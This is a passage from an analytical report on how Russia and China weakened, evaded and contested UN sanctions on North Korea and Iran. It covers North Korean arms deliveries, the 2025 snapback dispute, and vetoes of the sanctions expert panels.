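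If the deliveries took place, they were almost certainly illegal. The North Korea embargo has no gap like the one that left the S-300 out of the Iran sanctions. Resolution 1874 extended the embargo in 2009 to all arms supplied to North Korea except small arms, and resolution 2270 added small arms in 2016.

Russia allegedly helped North Korean engineers improve their missiles' guidance by telling them how the missiles had performed in Ukraine. Ukrainian officials reported a marked gain in accuracy by February 2025. Hwang reports that Ukrainian intelligence also thinks North Korea is using launch data from Russian strikes to improve the missiles' accuracy and warheads. But people on the ground can measure only where a missile lands, and better foreign parts or more careful assembly could also explain the gain.

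The MSMT reports that two North Korean banks on the UN sanctions list have used ruble accounts at MRB Bank in South Ossetia since November 2023. South Ossetia is a breakaway region of Georgia that Russia recognises as a separate state. Resolution 2270 makes each government responsible for banks on its territory or under its jurisdiction, so Russia could argue that it is not responsible for MRB Bank. That argument would be weak because South Ossetia depends on Russian troops and money.

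Resolution 1718 requires states to keep out people on the sanctions list, but Kim Jong Sik, a listed official of North Korea's munitions department, attended a military trade forum in Moscow in August 2024. This is the easiest of Russia's breaches to check, and Russia faced no penalty for it.

### The treaty of June 2024

Putin and Kim Jong Un signed a strategic partnership treaty in Pyongyang on 19 June 2024. Article 4 commits each country to provide military and other assistance without delay if an armed attack puts the other in a state of war. The article refers to Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises the right of self-defence. In April 2025, North Korea acknowledged its deployment and cited the treaty as justification.

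Article 16 of the treaty, on sanctions, rejects "unilateral coercive measures", meaning penalties that a state imposes on its own authority, such as American secondary sanctions. It does not mention the Security Council's sanctions. A treaty between two countries could not have cancelled those anyway, because under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's Charter obligations prevail over its other agreements.

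### Russia's defense

Russia and North Korea at first rejected reports of arms deals between them, as the Australian broadcaster SBS noted when the first North Korean missiles appeared in Ukraine. Missile debris made these denials hard to maintain. When the MSMT published its findings in May 2025, Russia's UN mission gave no immediate response, according to Dayton Daily News' *US and allies accuse North Korea and Russia*.

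The two governments have since cited the treaty and the right of self-defence as justification. But the ammunition began arriving nine months before they signed the treaty, and a North Korean missile hit Kharkiv seven months before Ukrainian troops entered Kursk. Ukraine was also defending itself against a Russian invasion, and a government that starts a war does not gain a right of self-defence when the invaded country's army crosses the border.

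North Korea makes the broader argument that the cooperation is a "legitimate exercise" of its sovereign rights, as quoted in *North Korea slams ‘hostile’ Western report on ties with Russia*. States may normally trade weapons with each other, but under Article 25 of the Charter, UN members accept that the Security Council can prohibit such trade, and Russia helped impose the ban on arms trade with North Korea.

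Russia's political argument is stronger than its legal one. Its diplomats say the sanctions failed to stop the weapons program and the United States will never agree to lift them. Moscow has also called North Korea's denuclearisation a "closed issue". If that is true, the sanctions can no longer achieve one of their purposes, and a government could reasonably ask the Council to rewrite them. Russia did so in March 2024, when it sought its sunset clause. In making that request, Russia treated the sanctions as still in force, although it had already been breaking them for six months.

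Russia can also point out that Western governments arm Ukraine. They do, on a huge scale, but no Security Council resolution forbids it.

Russia has faced no consequences inside the UN for any of this. In a letter sent to the Council with their report, the eleven governments conceded that their team does not replace the old panel (United Nations, 2025). They recommended adding more people, companies and ships to the sanctions list, but Russia sits on the committee that would have to agree.

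### Iranian drones and resolution 2231

Iran's arms sales to Russia raise a harder legal question. In the autumn of 2022 Russia began attacking Ukrainian cities and power stations with drones that Ukraine and Western governments identified as Iranian. Noronha and Viña (2022) wrote in *Iran, Russia Are Subverting The UN* that Iran had sent hundreds, and that Ukraine had disclosed the presence of Iranian trainers in occupied territory. Both worked at JINSA, a Washington group that favours a hard line on Iran, but the drones' wreckage supports their central claim.

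The Council's general ban on Iranian arms exports had expired in October 2020, but until October 2023 Resolution 2231 still required states to get the Council's permission before trading listed missile technology with Iran. The list came from the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of governments, including Russia, that coordinate their export controls. It covers drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres, which the Shahed-136 attack drone far exceeds. The United States, Britain and France concluded that Iran's drone transfers to Russia were illegal because nobody had asked the Council for permission.

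Iran and Russia replied that the paragraph concerned only goods that could help to deliver nuclear weapons, which a small propeller-driven drone cannot do. The wording favours the Western reading, because the paragraph covers everything on the list as well as any other goods that a state thinks could contribute to a nuclear delivery system. On the Russian reading, the list would add almost nothing. But the Russian argument was not absurd, since the restriction was part of a nuclear agreement. No court or UN body ever settled the matter.

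Russia also denied the facts, insisting that its drones were Russian. Iran at first denied supplying any. In November 2022 its foreign minister admitted that Iran had sent a small number, but said it had done so before Russia invaded Ukraine.

Noronha and Viña urged the European parties to the nuclear deal to trigger snapback over the drones, which would have restored the full arms ban. The Europeans did not do so until 2025. The existing restriction expired on 18 October 2023, and exports that had probably been illegal the day before became lawful. Russia also came to need fewer finished drones from Iran because it now assembles its own version, the Geran, at the Alabuga industrial zone, partly with North Korean labour, according to The Insider. By contrast, an army that fires shells has to keep buying more.

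### The partnership in late 2026

Moscow and Pyongyang are preparing for a relationship that outlasts the war. In April 2026 Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, said Russia was ready to sign a 2027–2031 military cooperation plan before the end of the year. The analyst Lim Eul-chul told The Korea Herald (*N. Korea, Russia signal next step in military ties with 5-year plan*) that the plan could include joint production, regular exercises and technology transfers. He thought that over five years such help could advance North Korea's satellites, missiles and nuclear-powered submarines.

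On 7 September the two countries opened their first road bridge, over the Tumen River. It has two lanes and can take up to 300 vehicles a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia, North Korea open first road link across shared border* (2026). Vehicles previously had to cross on wooden planks laid over the railway bridge. Outlook India's *Russia-North Korea Open First Road Bridge* reports that the Ukrainian group Truth Hounds warned the bridge could serve as a covert military route, but says the available reporting does not establish any such use. At full capacity, if half the vehicles were trucks each carrying one container out of North Korea, they could move 20,000 containers in about four and a half months. Trucks also carry no public tracking signal like the one that helped researchers follow the Angara.

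The partnership has limits. Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky warned in the summer that up to 50,000 more North Korean soldiers were coming, but they had not arrived by November. Andrii Kovalenko, who was a Ukrainian official tracking disinformation until September, believes Pyongyang refused a Russian request because it did not want to join an offensive in occupied Ukraine. But Han Ki-beom, a former deputy head of South Korea's intelligence service, thinks the slower fighting and the approach of winter left Pyongyang with little reason to send reinforcements, according to a Deutsche Welle article on the Taiwanese site UDN (2026).

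Ukrainian military intelligence went further on 26 November, claiming that Kim had suspended missile and shell deliveries in October after a Russian deputy foreign minister offered to help ease tensions between the two Koreas. Interfax-Ukraine's *Kim Jong Un halts military aid, missile supplies to Russia* adds that North Korea had closed its airspace to Russian military transport planes. Reuters could not confirm any of this, according to Fakti.bg's *North Korea temporarily halts missiles and shells for the Russian army*.

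There are good reasons to doubt a halt. Only ten days earlier, Zelensky had said that Russia was receiving dozens of North Korean missiles a month and that the number was rising. The Korea Times' *N. Korea, Russia hold economic cooperation meeting, agree to boost joint projects* (2026) reported that a joint economic committee met in Pyongyang on 27 November and agreed to step up joint projects. That same week, Bremer's *Russia, North Korea signed agreement on protecting classified information* (2026) reported that the two countries' security services had agreed to protect each other's secrets, up to Russia's highest level of classification. A brief halt is still possible, since governments can quarrel over one matter while their ministries keep cooperating on others.

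### A permanent member as customer

Russia was firing shells faster than it could make them, and North Korea had large stocks in the calibres that Russian guns use and factories to produce more. Few other countries could have supplied millions of rounds, and even fewer would have agreed to. China had no comparable need when it enforced sanctions laxly, because Chinese firms could get their coal and clothing elsewhere.

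The trade also helped North Korea in ways that smuggling coal could not. Coal earns money, but the government must evade other bans to turn that money into weapons. Russia's orders kept North Korea's arms factories busy, and Kovalenko says the country is raising its ammunition output. North Korean soldiers learned to fight with drones, and engineers could learn how their missiles performed against modern air defenses, which they could not have learned from tests at home.

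Each of these gains made North Korea a more useful supplier and gave Russia more reason to protect it from the Council. Russia had voted to stop North Korea from developing ballistic missiles, but by 2024 the Russian army stood to benefit from improvements to them.

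## The snapback of sanctions on Iran and the refusal to recognize it

A single Russian veto ended UN monitoring of North Korea. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal had tried to keep the veto from protecting Iran in the same way. Their snapback clause restored UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025 despite Russian and Chinese opposition. Both countries deny that the sanctions are back in force, and in September 2026 they vetoed the panel that was to monitor them.

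### How the clause reverses the veto

Iran would limit its nuclear program only if the Security Council lifted its sanctions. Reimposing them would ordinarily have required a new resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed even if Iran had openly broken the deal. If the Council had instead granted relief one year at a time, any permanent member could have ended it by vetoing the renewal, even without a complaint against Iran. Under snapback, relief continued until a participant in the deal complained, and then ended unless the Council voted to continue it.

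Paragraphs 11 and 12 of resolution 2231 set out the steps:

1. A state that takes part in the JCPOA notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of commitments under the deal.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that continues the relief. If no member submits one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, the old sanctions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

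The Council voted on whether to continue sanctions relief, so a single veto would end it. The United States, Britain or France could restore every UN sanction alone by filing a complaint and then vetoing continued relief, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. No court or expert body had to agree that Iran had broken the deal.

The snapback clause restored six resolutions at once, with no smaller penalty for a smaller breach. Iran had stated in the deal that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments, so a government that triggered snapback had to expect to lose the limits on enrichment. The power to trigger it also expired after ten years, on 18 October 2025.

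### The American exit and the attempt of 2020

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within its limits. He reimposed American sanctions in two stages that year, including secondary sanctions on foreign firms that bought Iranian oil. Britain, France and Germany (the E3) stayed in the deal, but most of their large companies left Iran to avoid losing the American market. Iran kept to the limits for another year and began to exceed them in mid-2019.

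Trump could have used snapback in 2018. The United States was still a participant in the nuclear deal, no other country had to accept its complaint, and it could have vetoed a resolution to continue sanctions relief. Instead, it announced that it was ending its participation, which weakened its claim when it tried to use snapback two years later.

In August 2020, two months before the UN arms embargo on Iran was due to expire, the United States asked the Security Council to extend it. Only the Dominican Republic joined the United States in voting yes. Russia and China voted against, and the other eleven members abstained. Six days later, on 20 August, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo delivered a snapback notice.

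American officials argued that the United States still counted as a participant because paragraph 10 of resolution 2231 lists it by name, and nobody had amended the list. Thirteen of the fifteen Council members, Britain and France among them, replied that a country cannot leave a deal and keep its rights under it. Indonesia, which held the Council's presidency, declined to submit the draft resolution that the snapback clause calls for. The United States declared on 19 September that the sanctions were back. The UN Secretary-General said he could not act while the matter was uncertain, and no committee or panel started work. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

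The United States held that the sanctions had returned automatically, because the clause requires no vote to restore them. But they had no effect in the UN because almost no other country accepted the US notice as valid. Britain and France were trying to save the deal and had a good legal argument, but they also took part in the first refusal to recognize a snapback, five years before Russia and China refused to recognize the one Britain and France triggered.

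### The votes of September 2025

The E3 had never left the deal, so nobody could object to their notice on that ground. They sent it on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the clause expired. That timing also meant the 30 days would end just before 1 October, when Russia was due to take over the Council's monthly presidency.

The E3 offered to extend the resolution if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Security Council Report reported that South Korea, as president, introduced the required draft on 8 September but delayed a vote while talks on an interim deal continued. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections.

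The Council voted on 19 September. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue the relief, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The draft needed nine votes and got four, so it would have failed even if no permanent member had used the much-disputed reversed veto.

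Russia and China tried again a week later with their own draft. It would have extended resolution 2231 to 18 April 2026, with the possibility of a further extension, and urged all the original participants to resume negotiations immediately. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records the same result, with the same countries on each side.

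Russia argued before the vote that the Cairo agreement showed Iran was meeting the E3's conditions. France answered that Iran had still not agreed to specific steps, especially on the location of about 450 kilograms of enriched uranium. Some elected members objected mainly that the extension was unconditional. Sierra Leone wanted concrete steps with deadlines, and Slovenia wanted defined conditions for any extra time. Their objections suggest that a draft with firm inspection dates might have won more support, although Iran would have had to accept those dates.

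The sanctions returned that weekend, at 8 p.m. on 27 September in New York, which was midnight GMT on 28 September. France uses the first date and Britain the second. The snapback restored the four sanctions resolutions of 2006 to 2010 and two others that had made demands of Iran without adding sanctions.

### The legal dispute

Russia's ambassador told the Council that there had been no snapback and there would be none. He made the argument most fully on 9 June 2026, in a meeting reproduced in UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026). He said that the E3's letter was not a valid notification, because the three countries had themselves violated the deal and had not first taken their complaint through the deal's dispute procedure in Vienna. He argued that South Korea therefore had no right to submit the draft voted on in the Council on 19 September, and that the vote had no legal effect.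 In his view, Resolution 2231 then expired on 18 October 2025, which ended the Council's involvement in the Iranian nuclear issue.

The claim that the E3 forfeited their rights has some basis in international law. In its 1971 opinion on South Africa's presence in Namibia, the International Court of Justice held that a party that does not fulfil its obligations cannot keep the rights it claims under the same relationship. Russia could also cite the E3's decision in October 2023 to keep missile and nuclear sanctions that the JCPOA had scheduled for removal that month. The E3 said the deal allowed this because Iran had been exceeding its limits for years. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, complained more broadly that after the Americans left the deal, the Europeans had done nothing effective to deliver the trade Iran expected.

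But the clause requires only that a participant believes there has been significant non-performance, as Britain's ambassador pointed out before the first vote. It does not require the complaining state to have kept its own commitments. If it did, Iran's supporters could have blocked any complaint by alleging an earlier breach, which would have defeated the purpose of reversing the veto. China's argument that the Council never reached a consensus on the E3's right to act has the same defect, since the negotiators designed the clause to work without a consensus.

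Whether the E3 had to exhaust the dispute procedure before triggering snapback is a closer question. Paragraph 11 does not require it, but the JCPOA expects a complaining state to describe its good-faith efforts to do so. The E3 opened the procedure in January 2020, and the participants never resolved the complaint. Russia can fairly say that a procedure left dormant for years was not exhausted, though by 2025 further meetings in Vienna had little chance of settling the complaint.

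The expiry date does not strengthen Russia's case. Paragraph 9 of resolution 2231 cancels the expiry if the old sanctions have already returned, and if the E3's notice was valid, they returned three weeks before 18 October. If the notice was invalid, the old sanctions never returned, and only the remaining restrictions in resolution 2231 could expire. Western governments say that only the paragraphs that suspended the sanctions have lapsed, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

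The Western reading fits the text better. Russia and China's political complaint is stronger than their legal argument, since the United States wrecked the deal by withdrawing in 2018 and then supported restoring sanctions on Iran for failing to keep it. No court has the power to settle the dispute. The Council or the General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, but it would not be binding.

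The UN Secretariat recognized the 2025 snapback, after refusing to take a position in 2020. It restored the 1737 Committee's website and sanctions list, and the IAEA resumed reporting under the old resolutions. Russia says the Secretariat breached Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids UN staff to take instructions from governments. Recognition by the Secretariat and most Council members is the main practical difference between the 2025 snapback and the American one in 2020.

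### A committee without a chair

Although Russia and China could not prevent the sanctions from returning, they could still keep the Council from administering them. The table lists the main votes in the dispute, with counts in the order for, against, abstaining.

| Date | Question before the Council | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 Sept 2025 | Continue sanctions relief | 4–9–2 | Failed; sanctions returned |
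| 26 Sept 2025 | Extend resolution 2231 by six months | 4–9–2 | Failed |
| 12 Mar 2026 | Hold a meeting on the 1737 Committee | 11–2–2 | Meeting held |
| 9 June 2026 | Hold a meeting on the 1737 Committee | 11–2–2 | Meeting held |
| 17 Sept 2026 | Renew the Panel of Experts for a year | 11–2–2 | Vetoed |
| 27 Oct 2026 | Hold a meeting on Iran's nuclear program | 11–2–2 | Meeting held |

Russia and China voted against each time in 2026, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The eleven votes in favor were enough to open a meeting, because the veto does not apply to procedural questions, but not enough to save the panel.

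The 1737 Committee on Iran has no chair. The Council allocates the chairs of its sanctions committees and other subsidiary bodies together. European members insist that the allocation include the Iran committee, and Russia and China refuse. The dispute has held up the other chairs too, and The National reported in mid-September that the Council had still not agreed on any allocation for 2026. Russia accuses the Europeans of holding the whole Council hostage. In March, Pakistan suggested handling the Iran committee separately, which would let the other committees get on with their work but leave the Iran committee without a chair.

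The Western members tried to work around the vacancy. In March the United States, as president of the Council, also acted as the committee's chair and drafted its 90-day report. Colombia prepared a similar report in June. Russia and China blocked both. An American diplomat called the June text entirely factual, but by adopting any report, whatever its content, Russia and China would have conceded that the committee exists.

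The panel never began work, although snapback had revived its mandate. Diplomats told The National that the Secretariat proposed eight experts in April 2026 and that China and Russia rejected them all. The mandate ran for only a year and was due to end on 26 September, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* notes that the committee, by contrast, has no fixed term. Any permanent member could therefore end the panel after a year by vetoing its renewal, even though none could have vetoed the snapback that restored it.

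The double veto on 17 September therefore ended no actual monitoring. But Russia and China can no longer revive the panel by relenting on the appointments, because reviving it will now take a new resolution. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said he voted against the panel because the committee it served was illegitimate, according to the Iranian agency Mehr News.

The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, gave another explanation: the experts would have reported on banned defence cooperation between Iran and its partners, and the veto was part of a wider effort to stifle sanctions monitoring. AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports her examples, which include ending the sanctions on Mali and delaying or refusing appointments to the panels on Yemen and the Central African Republic. Her government has an obvious interest in this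 account. But the dispute over snapback cannot explain why panels unrelated to Iran were obstructed, and Russia ended the North Korea panel in 2024 without denying that its mandate was valid.

The veto triggered a General Assembly debate on 1 October, which could not override it. China's deputy ambassador traced the deadlock to the American withdrawal in 2018, and the European Union's delegate said the need for experts was greater than ever, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

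### The referral of September 2026

A week before the panel vote, the IAEA's board had sent Iran's case to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. According to most accounts, the board voted 23 to 3 on 9 September, with eight abstentions and Russia, China and Niger opposed. Hindustan Times' *UN nuclear watchdog board 'reports' Iran to the UN Security Council* adds that one member did not vote because it was behind on its dues, which accounts for all 35 seats. The Lebanese site Al-Ahed, relaying Iran's state news agency, gives eight votes against as well as eight abstentions, but this is probably an error because the total would be 39 on a 35-member board.

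Russia and China voted for the previous referral, in February 2006, and within six months the Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment. This time, Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reports, the two countries joined Iran in a statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis". Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Gulf News' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*.

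The board's main concern was Iran's enriched uranium. Before Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The JCPOA had allowed 300 kilograms enriched to no more than 3.67 percent. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 percent, and enriching to 60 percent takes most of the work needed to reach that level. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. The agency has not been able to verify any of the stock since the attacks.

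Grossi briefed the Council on 27 October, after the usual vote on whether to meet. He said Iran was giving inspectors access only to the Bushehr power plant, according to A News. Báo Mới's *Hội đồng Bảo an LHQ tranh luận về chương trình hạt nhân* reports that Russia told the same meeting Iran was cooperating at the sites that had not been attacked. Grossi, however, said Iran was also withholding access to undamaged facilities. Iran has a better excuse for denying access to the bombed sites, where its ambassador to the IAEA says safe access is impossible.

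Inspectors began losing access with the bombing, three months before snapback, and snapback did not restore it. Iran abandoned the Cairo agreement in November 2025 and has since tied inspections to a wider settlement with the United States. In early November 2026 a senior Iranian official told Reuters that Iran had sent Washington a nuclear proposal through Qatar but would discuss it only after the United States met seven demands, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

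### Sanctions without the Council's machinery

In September 2025 Behnam Ben Taleblu, an Iran analyst at FDD, told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge snapback by whether Western governments could recreate the panel of experts. Snapback failed that test, but the test is a little too strict because governments can apply sanctions without a panel. The European Union reimposed its own measures within two days of the UN sanctions' return, including a ban on Iranian crude oil that is not in the UN texts. Banks and shipping companies in dozens of countries can now cite a UN legal duty when they turn away Iranian customers. Lifting the UN sanctions would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto.

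The clause secured all this because none of it depends on further decisions by the Council. Such decisions are needed to add a company to the sanctions list, appoint an expert or rule on an exemption, and Russia and China can block each of them. The UN list of Iranian names is therefore likely to stay much as it was before 2015, even though companies often change their names and owners.

The clause also could not make an unwilling state comply. A VOA editorial, which gives the American government's view, accuses Russia of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026. Any such delivery broke the heavy weapons ban in resolution 1929 on the Western reading, but was an ordinary sale on the Russian one. There was no panel to examine the evidence.

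Western governments are now considering a monitor that does not need the Council. France's ambassador said in September that his country would study how to enforce the sanctions, and AP mentioned a team modelled on the MSMT as a possibility. The United States was pressing for a new multilateral body by 1 October (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*) and repeated the plan at the meeting on 27 October. Like the MSMT, such a team could not add names to the UN list.

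The negotiators of 2015 could have protected the monitoring of the sanctions as well as the sanctions themselves. For example, they could have let the Secretary-General appoint the panel of experts without the Council's approval, and kept the panel in place until the Council voted to end it. Russia and China might have refused to vote for such a text, because snapback threatened only Iran, while independent experts could have reported on Russian and Chinese firms for as long as the sanctions lasted.

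## What China and Russia wanted from the sanctions

China and Russia weakened the sanctions on North Korea and Iran before voting for them, and later shielded both countries from UN monitors. Both governments preferred that neither country have nuclear weapons, but they valued other aims more and supported sanctions only as far as those aims allowed. This explanation fits the evidence better than some critics' conclusion that China and Russia never meant the sanctions to work.

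Neither China nor Russia publishes a ranking of its aims, so outsiders have to infer one. The clauses a government fought for and the losses it accepted are better evidence than its official statements, which it can make without giving anything up. Articles by a country's analysts are weaker evidence still, because analysts do not make policy. The ranking below follows that standard.

| Aim | Best evidence | Strength |
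|---|---|---|
| **China in Korea** | | |
| No war | Limits on force in the resolutions | Strong |
| No collapse of the North Korean state | Crude oil never banned | Strong |
| Fewer nuclear states | Votes, and the fall in recorded trade after 2017 | Moderate |
| No US troops at the border | Analysts' articles on containing the United States | Fairly weak |
| No refugees | Inference from geography | Weak |
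| **China in Iran** | | |
| Oil | Iran's oil exports left out of the UN sanctions | Strong |
| A partner outside US control | Interviews with Chinese analysts, arms sales | Moderate |
| **Russia** | | |
| Finishing the Bushehr reactor | Exemption in resolution 1737 | Strong |
| Arms sales | The gap for the S-300 in resolution 1929 | Moderate, since Russia then barred the sale itself |
| Status and a say in the outcome | Demand for a yearly vote on the North Korea sanctions | Moderate |

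### China in Korea

Saalman (2013), in *Balancing Chinese Interests on North Korea and Iran*, surveyed 825 Chinese-language articles on the two nuclear programs. The articles often named denuclearization as a Chinese aim but put peace and stability on the Korean peninsula first. Xu Jin of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences listed six interests: preventing war, denuclearization, North Korea's survival, peace and stability, containing American expansion in Northeast Asia, and stable relations with Washington.

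Denuclearization comes second on Xu's list, higher than Saalman's summary suggests. But of the other five interests, four are reasons to go easy on North Korea, and only stable relations with Washington are a reason to be strict. Western accounts usually attribute China's fear of a collapse to the refugees who would cross the border and the American troops who might move up to it. Xu's point about American expansion covers the troops, but his list does not mention refugees.

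China's official language softened early. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, China called the decision to test "wanton", a word it had reserved for the United States. It did not use the word again after the second test in 2009. One Chinese journal recommended an ambiguous policy toward North Korea and a "policy of delay", to keep the United States from striking first.

Saalman concluded that China was reacting more to Washington than to North Korea. In her account, China mediates when it expects the United States or its allies to do something extreme, and it does not necessarily want a lasting solution, because it benefits when the United States is preoccupied. She admits that analysts' articles may not explain everything the government does. Her survey ends in January 2013, before China voted for the sanctions that did the most damage to its own trade.

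### China in Iran

Iran does not border China, so a collapse there would have threatened China's oil supply but not its border. Crisis Group's *The Iran Nuclear Issue* (2010), a briefing based on interviews in Beijing, reported that Iran supplied 11.4 percent of China's crude oil imports, behind only Saudi Arabia and Angola. Iran awarded oil and gas contracts to Chinese companies in the hope that China would delay or block sanctions, a practice some Chinese analysts called Iran's "binding strategy".

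China also valued Iran as a counterweight to the United States, since most other large Gulf states were already American allies or friends. Analysts told Crisis Group they did not mind that the nuclear dispute tied up American attention. They did not want Iran to get a bomb, which could start an arms race among China's oil suppliers, but they saw no urgency, and most doubted that Iran could build one soon.

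Crisis Group predicted in a February 2010 briefing that China would delay and weaken new sanctions on Iran but not block them, and that it would support them if Russia did. It reasoned that China valued its ties with Washington more than its ties with Tehran. It also reported that a personal appeal from President George W. Bush had earlier helped President Hu Jintao override strong objections in Beijing to sanctions on Iran. China and Russia both voted for resolution 1929 less than four months after the briefing.

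The political scientist John Garver considered a darker possibility. Garver (2011), in *Is China Playing a Dual Game in Iran?*, asked whether China was cooperating with the United States for show while expecting to benefit from a nuclear-armed Iran. He thought nobody could answer with certainty. Two months later he returned to the question in *China's Iran Policies* (2011), testimony to a US congressional commission, and compared two explanations:

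- Strategic deception: China's leaders decided to help Washington just enough to look like a partner, while quietly working for Iran's success.
- Bureaucratic politics: the foreign ministry wanted good relations with Washington, the army wanted a strong anti-American Iran, the oil companies wanted contracts, and the leadership gave each of them something.

Garver leaned toward the bureaucratic politics explanation because it was simpler and matched what he knew of China's fragmented policymaking, though he called his account informed speculation. Most of China's conduct, including its delays, fits either explanation. Garver estimated that the delays probably gained Iran several years in total. In the talks on resolution 1929 alone, China took about three and a half months to agree to discuss a text.

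According to leaked American cables that Garver cites, Chinese diplomats offered in 2009 to help Washington and Tehran talk, and Premier Wen Jiabao urged Iran's first vice president to negotiate directly with the United States. This mediation fits a foreign ministry trying to protect both relationships better than a leadership secretly hoping for an Iranian bomb, which would have had little reason to promote a settlement that might prevent one.

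### Russia

Russia had more at stake in Iran than China did. It was building the Bushehr reactor and was Iran's largest arms supplier from 2002 to 2009, with China second. Sun Wei, a Chinese scholar quoted by Saalman, wrote that Russia treated Iran as a pillar of its Middle East policy and that China would therefore push Russia to the front. In the 2006 talks, Russian diplomats did lead the resistance to sanctions and, in Crisis Group's description, the Chinese hid behind them.

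Russia could protect the Bushehr reactor project and still vote against Iranian enrichment. It planned to sell the fuel for the reactor, and an Iran that enriched its own uranium might eventually need less Russian fuel.

The desire for status is harder to prove, because material interests usually gave China and Russia reason to act the same way. Ungar counted Britain, France and the United States as the lead drafters for twelve of the UN's fourteen sanctions regimes in 2024. A permanent member that seldom writes the first draft gets its influence mainly by objecting, and the yearly vote Russia demanded would have given it regular influence of this kind over the North Korea sanctions. But by then Russia also wanted to protect its arms purchases from North Korea, and Ungar thinks it ended the UN panel partly to signal support for Pyongyang.

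### When enforcing is worth the cost

A government can sincerely oppose a bomb and still decide not to enforce sanctions. Under a simple decision rule, it enforces when

Δp·V > c + q·L + g

Here Δp is how much the government's own enforcement reduces the chance of a bomb, and V is the value the government puts on preventing the bomb. By enforcing the sanctions, the government loses trade, c, and gives up g, what it would otherwise gain from dealing with the target. It also faces an expected loss of q times L, where q is the added risk that the target state collapses and L is the government's loss if that happens. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, so in its case Δp has to mean the reduction in the chance that it keeps its weapons or builds many more.

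The numbers in the table only illustrate the rule, since nobody has measured any of them. Every row uses V = 100, c = 2 and L = 150.

| Case | Benefit | Cost | Enforces? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δp = 0.1, q = 0.05, g = 0 | 10 | 2 + 7.5 + 0 = 9.5 | Yes |
| The target offers something useful: g = 5 | 10 | 2 + 7.5 + 5 = 14.5 | No |
| Collapse looks slightly likelier: q = 0.06, g = 0 | 10 | 2 + 9 + 0 = 11 | No |
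| Another power keeps supplying the target: Δp = 0.05, q = 0.05, g = 0 | 5 | 2 + 7.5 + 0 = 9.5 | No |

Lost trade is a small part of the downside in these examples. The risk of collapse accounts for most of it in the first row, and one extra percentage point of that risk is enough to reverse the decision. A neighbour of North Korea could therefore value disarmament as highly as the United States does and still hold back from enforcing sanctions. The last row shows how one power's defection can lead to another's. If Russia supplies what China withholds, China's enforcement achieves less, so China has less reason to enforce.

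The rule leaves out what Washington offers or threatens, which mattered a great deal to China. Adding this to the benefit as u changes the second row. With u = 5, the benefit rises to 15, just above the cost of 14.5, so the government enforces the sanctions even though it cares no more about the bomb than before.

But Washington can reward or punish only what it can observe. A government that enforces sanctions mainly to satisfy Washington will vote for them and stop the trade that appears in its customs records, but it will put less effort into catching smugglers. China behaved much like this after 2017, although poor control of its coast and local officials would have produced a similar pattern, so we can't infer its motive from the smuggling alone.

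### The costs they accepted in 2010 and 2017

In a commentary published by the Carnegie Endowment (2009), George Perkovich observed that China and Russia had not shown they were willing to accept losses over Iran. Singh (2011), writing for the Washington Institute, accused China of actively undermining the sanctions it voted for, by diluting them and then applying them weakly and unevenly. Yet the two governments took some serious losses, which they should have avoided if they never meant to enforce anything.

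China gave up business in Iran in 2010. Its companies had signed eight new energy deals there in 2009, many for projects that Western firms had abandoned. In mid-2010, according to Garver, the Chinese government told its companies to slow down. The state oil company CNPC reportedly stopped work on one large oil field and delayed drilling at a gas field. China's crude imports from Iran fell by 7.9 percent that year, while its imports from Iraq rose by 56.9 percent.

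Iran was furious, and its oil minister flew to Beijing in August to demand faster work. The head of its nuclear program, Ali Akbar Salehi, had already mocked China for supporting resolution 1929. He recalled that China used to call the United States a paper tiger and wondered what to call China now.

Resolution 1929 did not require this slowdown, because it left Iran's oil industry alone. Garver thinks the most likely cause was bargaining with Washington, which was threatening foreign oil companies with new penalties and apparently offering China better access to energy elsewhere. China may also have wanted to depend less on a supplier at risk of war. Either way, the slowdown is evidence that China would make sacrifices to protect its relations with the United States or its oil supply, but only weak evidence that it would do so to uphold a UN resolution.

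Enforcement of the resolution itself looked worse. According to a newspaper report cited by Singh, an American official gave China a "significant list" in October 2010 of Chinese firms suspected of helping Iran's weapons programs in breach of UN sanctions. Weak control may explain some of the suspected breaches, since Crisis Group noted that China's export controls had become harder to enforce as its economy decentralized.

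In 2010 Russia also barred the sale of S-300 missiles to Iran, although the UN resolution did not require it to. Russia gave up the contract for five years and angered Iran.

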